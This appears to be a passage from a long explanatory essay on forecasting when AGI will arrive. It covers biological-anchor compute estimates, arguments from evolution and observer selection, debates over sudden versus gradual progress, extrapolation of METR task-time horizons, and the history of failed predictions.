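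Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by changing one thing at a time. They might train systems of the same size with and without the transformer's comparisons, or give identical systems different amounts of human text, and then measure how quickly each learns an unfamiliar game. If a system without those comparisons learned just as quickly, that would weaken the case for a special relational mechanism in machines, though the case for one in apes and humans would still depend on experiments with them.

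## AGI forecasts that reason from brains and evolution

Long before language models could hold a conversation, people were using evidence about brains and evolution to forecast when machines would match human intelligence. Some estimate how much computing a brain needs and work out when companies will be able to afford that much. Others argue that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. Some expect AI to improve as suddenly as human abilities did after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. All these arguments depend on an assumption about why humans can learn so much more than other animals.

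### From one lifetime to all of evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, circulated a forecast that relied on biological anchors, which are estimates of the computing needed for AGI based on a brain, a lifetime of learning or evolution. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". Her forecast was strictly about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

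Her forecast assumes that a lack of computing power is the main thing holding AI back, that the amount of computation a brain or evolution used indicates how much a machine will need, and that we can predict how quickly that amount will become affordable.

One anchor is a single lifetime of learning. If a brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second, it does about $10^{24}$ in the first 32 years (about $10^9$ seconds) of life. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, Cotra's inputs gave a higher figure of about $10^{27}$, which she raised to $10^{28}$, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

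At the other extreme, a developer might need as much computing as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about $10^{21}$ animals were alive at any time, with the average computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. If each did roughly 3,000 operations a second for a billion years, the total would be about $10^{41}$ operations.

She gave most of her weight to the anchors between these two, which start with a neural network that does about as much computing per second as a brain. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander explains that such a network would have about $10^{15}$ parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Training it would take about $H \times 10^{30}$ operations, where $H$ is the "horizon", the number of seconds it takes to find out whether an action was good. Someone playing a slot machine finds out in a second,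 but someone who starts a company may have to wait ten years. Learning from the slower feedback would take about 300 million times as much computing.

If the computing available for training grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the time it takes to get from $C_1$ operations to $C_2$ is

$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(C_2/C_1)}{\log_{10} g}$$

At fivefold growth a year, it takes about 24 years to cover the 17 powers of ten from $10^{24}$ to $10^{41}$. From Cotra's adjusted figure of $10^{28}$, the gap is 13 powers of ten, which takes about 19 years.

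| Anchor | What it assumes a machine needs | Operations (median) | Cotra's weight | Years after the lifetime anchor, at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does while growing up, adjusted upwards | $10^{28}$ | 5% | 0 |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within about 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% | 6 |
| Genome | A brain's processing power, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% | 7 |
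| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within about 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% | 9 |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after up to about 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% | 13 |
| Evolution | All the computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% | 19 |

The other 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are too low. Two people's forecasts could differ by nearly two decades just because one trusts the lifetime anchor and the other trusts the evolution anchor. Cotra combined the anchors and got about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

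Animals give some reason to doubt that the amount of computing determines ability. Ravens, for instance, match chimpanzees on many tests with a much smaller brain. The lifetime anchor also leaves out culture. If we counted $10^{24}$ operations for each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, the total would be $10^{35}$. That is far too high, since many died young and few contributed to any given discovery. A language model also learns from discoveries people have already made, so $10^{24}$ may be the relevant figure, but only for a machine that learns from people.

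### Yudkowsky's objection and how the forecast fared

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and machines use computing so differently that we can infer little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. By analogy, an engineer could not work out how much fuel a jet needs from how much grass a goose eats, although both fly. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant.

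The forecast can be defended as a rough upper limit on when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI points out that training one enormous model is an unusually crude way to build AI, so a better method could only bring the date forward. This is reasonable if the anchors are high enough, but Yudkowsky's objection applies to that assumption too. A commenter on Cotra's announcement makes another defence, that anyone who disagrees can change the inputs. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the computing requirement and assume it falls more slowly. This makes the framework useful for locating disagreements, but the forecast then depends less on the anchors.

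In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander writes that the forecast of a date in the 2050s now seems implausibly late. He attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that give the same performance with less computing. Cotra's main source was a study of AlexNet, a 2012 program that recognised objects in pictures. The computing needed to match its performance fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress towards transformative AI, with the computing needed halving every two to three years, because researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined task.

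The most advanced models improved much faster than forecast. Alexander cites John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check a later version of Cotra's model. The computing available to developers grew about 3.6-fold a year, and their methods became about three times as efficient each year. Together, these increased effective computing 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the forecasts.

The assumed growth rate mattered about as much as the choice of anchor. GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ operations to train in 2020. If AGI needs $3 \times 10^{34}$, closing the gap takes 21 years at 3.6-fold growth a year but only 11 at 10.7-fold, which moves the date from 2041 to 2031. Cotra's own date was later because she expected growth to slow down. Crox's recalculation gave 2030.

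Alexander also notes that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes her result. He isn't sure whether her average was a good method or just lucky. We can't yet tell, because measuring growth in computing doesn't show how much computing AGI needs. Alexander thinks no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has arrived. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would find better ones first, so AGI would come sooner either way. Models that spend more computing on reasoning before they answer may count slightly in Yudkowsky's favour, since Cotra's forecast counted only the computing used in training.

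*Open Thread 422* reports a further criticism by David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra estimated that the machine learning algorithms of 2020 were roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and, as Schneider-Joseph points out, would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. But 20 years of progress reduces the computing needed for a task 256-fold, even if it halves only every two and a half years.

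### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec both argued that because evolution produced human intelligence, people can probably build something equivalent before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out one version of the argument:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, doing so was not extremely hard for evolution.
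3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

Shulman and Bostrom mainly ask whether human-level intelligence was hard to evolve. Everyone who wonders about this lives on a planet where it did evolve, whether that happens on most planets with life or on only one in $10^{1000}$. This is an observation selection effect. Similarly, someone who interviews only lottery winners will find that they all bought winning tickets, whatever the odds were.

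Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. In one thought experiment, a fair coin decides whether ten people or 1,000 wake up in numbered rooms, and you find yourself in one of the first ten. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random person among those who exist. Your chance of being in the first ten rooms is 100% if there are ten people and 1% if there are 1,000, so the odds are 100 to 1 that there are ten. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is already evidence that many people exist. This makes the larger group 100 times as likely as the smaller one before you see your room number, and seeing that you are in the first ten brings the odds back to even.

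The Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports the second step of the argument. If intelligence evolves easily, the universe should contain vastly more observers like us, so our existence makes easy evolution very likely. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if the other evidence favoured very rare intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that rare. They accept that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we have to look at how evolution actually went.

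### What crows and octopuses leave open

The selection effect guarantees that every step needed for human intelligence happened at least once, in our own ancestors, but not that anything similar happened in other lineages. Shulman and Bostrom therefore give weight to evidence from octopuses and crows. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Complex learning, memory and tool use later evolved in both lineages, so evolving these abilities from a simple nervous system was probably not extraordinarily hard.

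The lineages could still have shared some luck before they split. All these animals inherited nervous systems, which seem to have evolved only once, and they may have inherited some less obvious advantage too. Eyes, for instance, evolved many times, but always with light-sensitive proteins that a common ancestor already had. A crow's brain might also work in a way that evolution could not extend to human intelligence, just as engineers can't easily extend a chess program to other kinds of thinking.

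Crows and octopuses provide no evidence about how hard the last step to human-level intelligence was, because neither took it. Human-level intelligence has evolved once that we know of, but this doesn't show that the step was easy, since observers were bound to find at least one case. The lack of a second case doesn't show that it was hard either, since the first species to take the step may prevent others from following. Humans occupied the niche of the dominant tool user, and all the other hominins are extinct. In slides on the subject, Shulman lists the remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the step from a chimpanzee's or crow's level to ours may be hard, or the common ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

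*Computation complexity of AGI design* describes one way the last step could have been hard. A crude mental component might work for a narrow range of problems until, by extraordinary luck, a much better one replaces it. A special human mechanism for comparing relations could be one of these better components, though nobody has shown that it was so unlikely to evolve.

The timing of evolution's hard steps provides some further evidence. The economist Robin Hanson compares these steps to locks that people have an hour to pick by trial and error. If we hear only from people who opened every lock, the hard locks will all seem to have taken about equally long, even if one would normally take a million years. Likewise, on planets where evolution completed every hard step, the steps should be spaced fairly evenly in time.

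In this model, the chance of completing $n$ hard steps within time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$. Suppose there were seven such steps, and that intelligence appeared after 4.4 billion years on a planet habitable for 5.5 billion. The share of successful planets that would finish this early is

$$\left(\frac{4.4}{5.5}\right)^7 \approx 21\%$$

With many more steps, finishing so early would be very unusual, so the number of hard steps was probably small. If the last of seven happened recently, the other six should be scattered over the previous 4.4 billion years, and the chance that any of them fell within the past 6 million years is under 1%. Shulman and Bostrom similarly infer that at most one hard step has occurred since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor. But even one would undermine the argument if it made human intelligence possible.

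Even then, engineers wouldn't have to repeat evolution's search. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that animals have about $10^{25}$ neurons between them at any time. At 1,000 operations per neuron per second, simulating a billion years of evolution would take about $3 \times 10^{44}$ operations, or 3,000 times Cotra's figure for evolution. Simulating the neurons in more detail could multiply that by $10^7$. Selecting directly for intelligence would greatly reduce the computation, but they can't say whether by a factor of $10^5$ or $10^{25}$.

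Engineers can also study working brains and train machines on what people have written, neither of which evolution could do. The skills of language models are now more direct evidence that engineers can build broad intelligence than anything in the evolutionary record.

### Chimpanzees, humans and sudden progress

A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same basic structure. Yet chimpanzees have not built a campfire, let alone gone to the Moon as humans have. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a modest improvement in a mind can hugely increase its abilities. If he is right, an AI might stay fairly unimpressive for years and then overtake people after a small change in its size or design.

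In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned an unstated premise of this argument, that evolution had been selecting for what humans later achieved. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced in forests, not ones that could do science or design technology. Simple changes may therefore have been enough to make them much better at these things, but selection would have done little to favour those changes. When the same skills became useful to human ancestors, progress could be fast. AI developers, by contrast, are already trying to make their systems useful, so they should find most of the easy improvements as they go.

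Shulman and Bostrom similarly point out that evolution "was not aiming at this outcome" and that greater intelligence has drawbacks, such as higher energy use and slower maturation. Christiano's explanation also fits a common pattern in technology. A manufacturer that has always designed bicycles for comfort could probably make them much faster within a year of first caring about speed, but the next improvement of the same size would take far longer.

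However, AI developers don't work equally hard on every ability. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 could be an example of Christiano's pattern, with fast progress on a skill that developers had neglected. If so, large jumps in particular abilities are still possible, even if AI's overall usefulness grows more smoothly. Yudkowsky could reply that a neglected ability might be the one that matters most, such as the ability to do AI research.

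On the cultural reading, the comparison exaggerates what the change in the brain achieved. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without writing or metal tools. If most of the difference between chimpanzees and astronauts is accumulated knowledge, then a small biological change let people start accumulating it, and the rest took many generations. Language models begin with much of that knowledge, so they already have some of the benefit and needn't repeat the jump.

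Even if the cultural reading is right, AI progress may not be gradual. Machines can make exact copies of what they learn and share them with thousands of other machines at once, whereas a human apprentice may need years to learn a skill and will still make mistakes. If AI systems began to improve on each other's discoveries with little human help, they might accumulate knowledge much faster than people ever did.

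### Byrnes's simple core

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, argued in 2025 that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet. In his view, the human cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. He argues that this design has to fit in a small genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet it let people invent farming, science and rockets.

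Byrnes doesn't think language models have this core or will ever get it through more training. He expects a different kind of AI to learn from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing that developers used for language models in 2022. Epoch AI puts Google's PaLM, a large model from that year, at about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A thousandth of that is 1/400 of even the unadjusted figure for a human lifetime. If Byrnes is right, computing power hasn't been the main obstacle for years, and a small team could make a sudden breakthrough with hardware that many people already own.

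Chimpanzees have a cortex too, so the core can't by itself explain why humans learn more than chimpanzees do. Crows learn without a layered cortex, so the core would have to be something that very different brains can share. A short algorithm can still be hard to find, as Byrnes accepts. He compares it to a mathematical proof that takes decades to discover but looks elegant afterwards. That answers the objection that someone would already have found the algorithm, but it also means that the lack of success so far is weak evidence about when someone will.

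Byrnes's pessimism about language models is easier to test. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make it harder to argue that such models can't learn efficiently. But they still need an enormous amount of training first, and the standard he set, starting and running billion-dollar companies without human help, is much higher. Other neural network designs perform about as well as the transformer but not much better. This may mean that scale matters more than design, or that they all lack what Byrnes is looking for.

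### The explanation behind each forecast

| Argument | What it assumes about the human difference | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Broad ability comes mostly from enough capacity and learning | Evidence that humans have a special mechanism that more computing would not produce |
| Evolution did it, so engineers can | No particular explanation, as long as the last step did not need extraordinary luck | Evidence that human intelligence depends on a very improbable mechanism |
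| Yudkowsky's sudden progress | A small change in individual minds made most of the difference | Evidence that most of the difference came from accumulated knowledge |
| Christiano's gradual progress | Human ancestors quickly improved at skills that evolution had neglected | A sudden jump in the overall usefulness of AI while developers were already trying to improve it |
| The cultural reading | A small change let people start accumulating knowledge | A machine that learned as broadly as people do without human knowledge |
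| Byrnes's simple core | A general learning algorithm, plus something that makes humans better at using it than chimpanzees | Language models that learn and carry out long projects as well as people do |

In Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory of what sets humans apart, a little more memory lets a mind discover rules that it could previously only memorise. If that also applies to machines, Cotra could be right that capacity grows steadily, and Yudkowsky could still be right that some important abilities will arrive suddenly. A forecaster would need to know how much capacity each ability requires, which the theory doesn't yet specify even for apes.

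## AGI forecasts that extrapolate trends without a theory

Many forecasters predict when AGI will arrive by measuring how fast AI is improving and extending the trend to a level they associate with AGI. Their forecasts don't mention brains or evolution. Someone with a thermometer can use the same method to predict when a pan of water will boil. If the water is at 60°C and warms by 10 degrees a minute, it will boil in four minutes. But this works only because people already know that water boils, and that it does so at 100°C. The same readings from an unfamiliar liquid wouldn't be enough to predict when it would boil.

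AGI is like the unfamiliar liquid, which suggests an argument about why it is so hard to date:

1. To date AGI from a trend, a forecaster must know that the measured quantity leads to AGI and what value it will have when AGI arrives.
2. A theory of general intelligence could supply both, and so could experience with earlier AGIs.
3. Nobody has such a theory or such experience.
4. Forecasters therefore choose the quantity and the value by judgement, and their dates are no more certain than those choices.

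Trends can be useful without a theory, just as a thermometer shows how fast an unfamiliar liquid is heating up. How much the lack of a theory matters depends on how far the forecast date moves when the forecaster makes a different choice.

### From 16 hours to a working year

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's results. One way to write the curve is

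$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $b$ is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people.

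In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, the time it takes to grow from $h_0$ to $h_1$ is

$$T = d \log_2\!\left(\frac{h_1}{h_0}\right)$$

Getting from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes seven doublings. Estimates of the doubling time vary. The original paper found seven months for the period since 2019. In January, METR (2026) gave 89 days for models released since 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the current figure at four months.

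| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | At 89 days each | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| 6,000 hours (three working years) | 8.6 | 25 months | 34 months | 60 months |

Counting from May 2026, the dates range from March 2027 to May 2031. Nothing known about general intelligence favours one row over another. A year is a natural length for a budget or a contract, but a mind that can do a year's work on software may or may not be able to learn anything a person can.

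The starting point affects the dates less. In March, METR (2026) estimated that errors in the task lengths might have inflated the best models' horizons, and that correcting the errors could reduce those horizons by about 30%, with a range of 0% to 60%. If horizons double every four months, a 30% reduction delays every date in the table by about two months, and a 60% reduction by about five.

### Beyond the range of the measurements

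METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The calculation therefore starts near the limit of reliable measurement and extends the trend another 125-fold. Even below 16 hours, the evidence for long tasks is weak. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the others would take.

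The slope also depends on which tasks are used. When METR revised its task set in January, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the estimates for old models went down and those for recent ones went up.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. By METR's January figures, models took 23 months to get from 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) to an hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which included the easy stretch. They then took nine months to get from one hour to more than five (Claude Opus 4.5). Underlying progress must have sped up even more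 than the doubling times suggest. This acceleration could continue, but a steady doubling time would depend on it offsetting the greater difficulty of longer tasks.

A more basic problem is that the line might not stay straight. One of the original paper's main authors discusses this in a note on the measure's limitations from METR (2026). A true AGI might have no limit on the length of task it can complete, in which case its horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never gets there, so at some point the doublings would have to come faster and faster. Suppose the first takes $d$ months and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the one before. Then $n$ doublings take

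$$T = d\,\frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes four months and each later doubling takes $r$ times as long as the one before. With $r = 0.9$, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours after 21 months and becomes infinite after 40. With $r = 1.1$, it reaches 2,000 hours after 38 months and never becomes infinite. There is little data to choose between such values. According to the METR note, one parameter of this kind can move a prominent forecast of automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

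All these calculations concern software, while AGI by most definitions requires far more. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen. If these horizons also doubled every four months, they would be about two years behind those for software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of around two hours on software but about two minutes on making coffee in a real kitchen.

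METR has since tried to measure some of what its first tasks left out. On 20 November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Models continued to improve exponentially at some tasks. But when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models on tasks that a computer can check, so progress on those tasks is doubtful evidence of progress on others.

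In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam makes a similar objection using company data. He argues that OpenAI's and Google's models handle much shorter tasks in the companies' own research than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. His evidence includes little or nothing from Anthropic, which has not released comparable data. It is still good evidence that horizons can grow at different rates on tidy tasks and on ordinary work. If they do, a forecaster has to decide which trend leads to AGI.

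### How forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, is unusually open about these choices. It has tried to forecast when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the 80%-success horizon he thought this would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With four-month doublings, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was unclear which horizon would mark an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They added two other methods, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers.

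The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. In April 2026, he moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI.

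On 5 November, METR published a study of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. It also said that Anthropic had removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most useful. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

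The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, read the same study and put the chance not far below 50%. He thought some people were overreacting to evidence that should have changed their minds months earlier. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that progress would be gradual, now expects it to be very rapid very soon.

Other forecasts concern different events, some of them expected much later. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2025. The median expert expected AI's effects on society by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". The panel was divided about particular achievements, such as whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040.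 A quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

The table shows forecasts by AI researchers and by users of Metaculus, a forecasting website. The figures come from the same review and from a page of Yudkowsky and Soares's book supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*

| Forecasters | Event | Median date, with the year of the forecast |
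|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | General AI by the website's own criteria | About 2070 (2020), 2049 (2021), 2037 (2022), 2033 (2023), about 2033 (early 2026) |
| AI researchers in a large survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023) |
| AI researchers in the same survey | Full automation of labour | 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023) |

The Metaculus forecast moved by 37 years in three years, then was about the same three years later, although AI had improved enormously in between. Perhaps its users in 2023 had already expected that progress. But the forecast moved 16 years earlier between 2021 and 2023, so it cannot have been as well founded in 2021 as its exact date suggested.

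### Disagreements about facts and about concepts

Sarma and colleagues wrote their review for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, with language models drafting most of the text and people checking it. They conclude that different definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. Wording made a large difference in the survey of AI researchers, where the questions about machines outperforming humans and replacing their labour produced medians 69 years apart. Similarly, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

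Other disagreements are about facts. Sarma and colleagues identify three main ones: whether larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI, how quickly AGI would change the economy, and how quickly AI would improve once it reached human level. People with similar training who work at the same organisation and look at the same data still disagree about such questions.

The second and third are factual, because people could settle them by waiting and measuring, but the first is partly conceptual. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether the next, much larger models can handle new kinds of problems. But they admit that nobody can reliably distinguish a model that generalises from one that fills gaps between its training examples. Both sides could therefore see the same score and disagree about what it measured, as researchers did with ravens that saved tokens for the next day.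 Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that more data will not resolve these disputes until someone frames them better.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Engineers have often made steady progress without a deep theory. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded the theory of heat engines in 1824. Sarma and colleagues mention Moore's law, the trend in the number of transistors on a chip, as a case where extrapolation worked fairly well. Chess is a closer comparison. In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted from the improvement of chess programs that one would beat the best human players by 2000. Deep Blue did so in 1997, and neither Kurzweil nor Deep Blue's developers had a theory of general intelligence.

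These cases show that forecasting doesn't always need a deep theory. But Kurzweil knew what rating a program had to reach, because chess rates people and programs on the same scale and he could look up the champion's rating. Moore's law predicted the number of transistors, which engineers were counting, but not when a computer would first hold a conversation. It was also partly self-fulfilling, because chip companies used it as a schedule. AI companies might come to treat time horizons the same way, which would make the trend steadier, but forecasters still wouldn't know which point on it corresponds to AGI.

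Steam engines also illustrate what a trend can miss. Carnot's theory implies that the largest share of heat an engine can turn into work is

$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C, this is $1 - 313/423$, or 26%. An engineer who had seen efficiency double from 3% to 6% and then to 12% might have expected 48% after two more doublings, but no engine working between those temperatures could reach it. Theory might reveal a similar ceiling for current AI, or show that there isn't one nearby.

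AI forecasts based on trends have had mixed results so far. METR's horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, whereas doubling every seven months would have given a factor of 2.4. The paper had noted that the trend might be speeding up. *AI 2027*, published about two weeks after the paper, overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later raised this figure to about 75%. These are respectable results for predictions a year ahead, but neither tests a prediction of when AGI will arrive.

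People built steam engines before they understood how they worked, so the lack of a theory of general intelligence is no reason to think that AGI is far away. AGI could arrive while researchers are still arguing about what general intelligence is.

### Claims that an ingredient is missing

Some researchers confidently expect AGI to take a long time because they think current systems lack something essential, such as common sense, planning, reliability or the ability to keep learning after training. Yann LeCun, for instance, has long argued that language models lack an internal model of the world.

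Earlier claims of this kind have often fared badly. Yudkowsky describes one in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. At a conference where famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. One named Winograd schemas, which test common sense through pronouns. For example, a program must work out that "it" is the trophy in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Programs were getting 50% to 60% right, and the researcher was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90% within the two years. The prediction seems to have held, but programs reached about 90% in 2019, only months after the two years ended.

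Yudkowsky and Soares give more recent examples. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it that July. In May 2025 the *New York Times* reported that there was no hard evidence that AI could recognise irony, though models had often done so since at least late 2024. In March 2026 the best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, but the benchmark remained unbeaten for only about six months.

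Yudkowsky and Soares chose these examples to make a point, and forecasts on the other side have failed just as badly. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts could not be distinguished from those of non-experts or from past failed forecasts.

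When a machine does a task that someone predicted it couldn't, the forecaster may still have been right about which ingredient of intelligence machines lack. If someone says that a machine needs common sense to understand pronouns, and a machine then succeeds, either it has common sense or the task never required it. Yudkowsky himself points out that when AI does something impressive surprisingly early, the task has often turned out to have a simple solution. Deep Blue played chess without general intelligence, so people who thought chess required it were wrong about chess, but they could still have been right that computers lacked it.

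The record therefore gives good reason to distrust anyone who says that a particular task is decades away, but it is weaker evidence that nothing is missing. A model that cannot retain what it learns from one month to the next lacks something that people have. Whether AGI requires that ability depends on the definition of AGI and on whether developers can find a substitute. Without a theory, a critic who says an ingredient is missing can make the claim more credible by naming in advance an unfamiliar test that a system without that ingredient should fail.

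### Why ignorance widens the range in both directions

Yudkowsky argues in the same essay that to know AGI is decades away, we would have to know which pieces of the puzzle are missing and how hard they are to find, and that we are unlikely to know this until the puzzle is nearly complete. Not knowing how to do something feels much the same two years before a breakthrough as 50 years before. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

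The essay is mostly about people who are too sure AGI is far off, but its reasoning also applies to people who are sure it's near. To know that AGI will arrive in 2027, we would have to know that no piece is missing, or that developers will find any missing piece in time. Recent progress makes this more plausible but doesn't prove it.

A forecaster who doesn't know whether current methods are enough for AGI has to take both early and late dates seriously. Suppose, using invented numbers, that at the end of 2026 she gives a 50% chance that current methods are enough, in which case AGI arrives by the end of 2030. She gives the other 50% to the possibility that an idea is missing, which researchers have a 5% chance of finding in any year, and assumes that AGI follows at once. Her chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is then about 59%. It would be 100% if she were certain that current methods were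 enough, and about 19% if she were certain that an idea was missing. She also has about a 10% chance that AGI won't have arrived by 2058.

People can know that a technology is coming without knowing when. The physicist Leo Szilard was the first to see that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and in 1939 he wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that he could not have said in the letter that the first weapon would be ready to test in six years.

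By late 1942 physicists could make a much more precise prediction. They knew that a chain reaction sustains itself once each fission causes, on average, at least one more. As Fermi's team stacked layers of graphite and uranium in Chicago, they measured the neutrons and predicted roughly which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. They were extrapolating a trend too, but they knew from theory what to measure and what value it had to reach.
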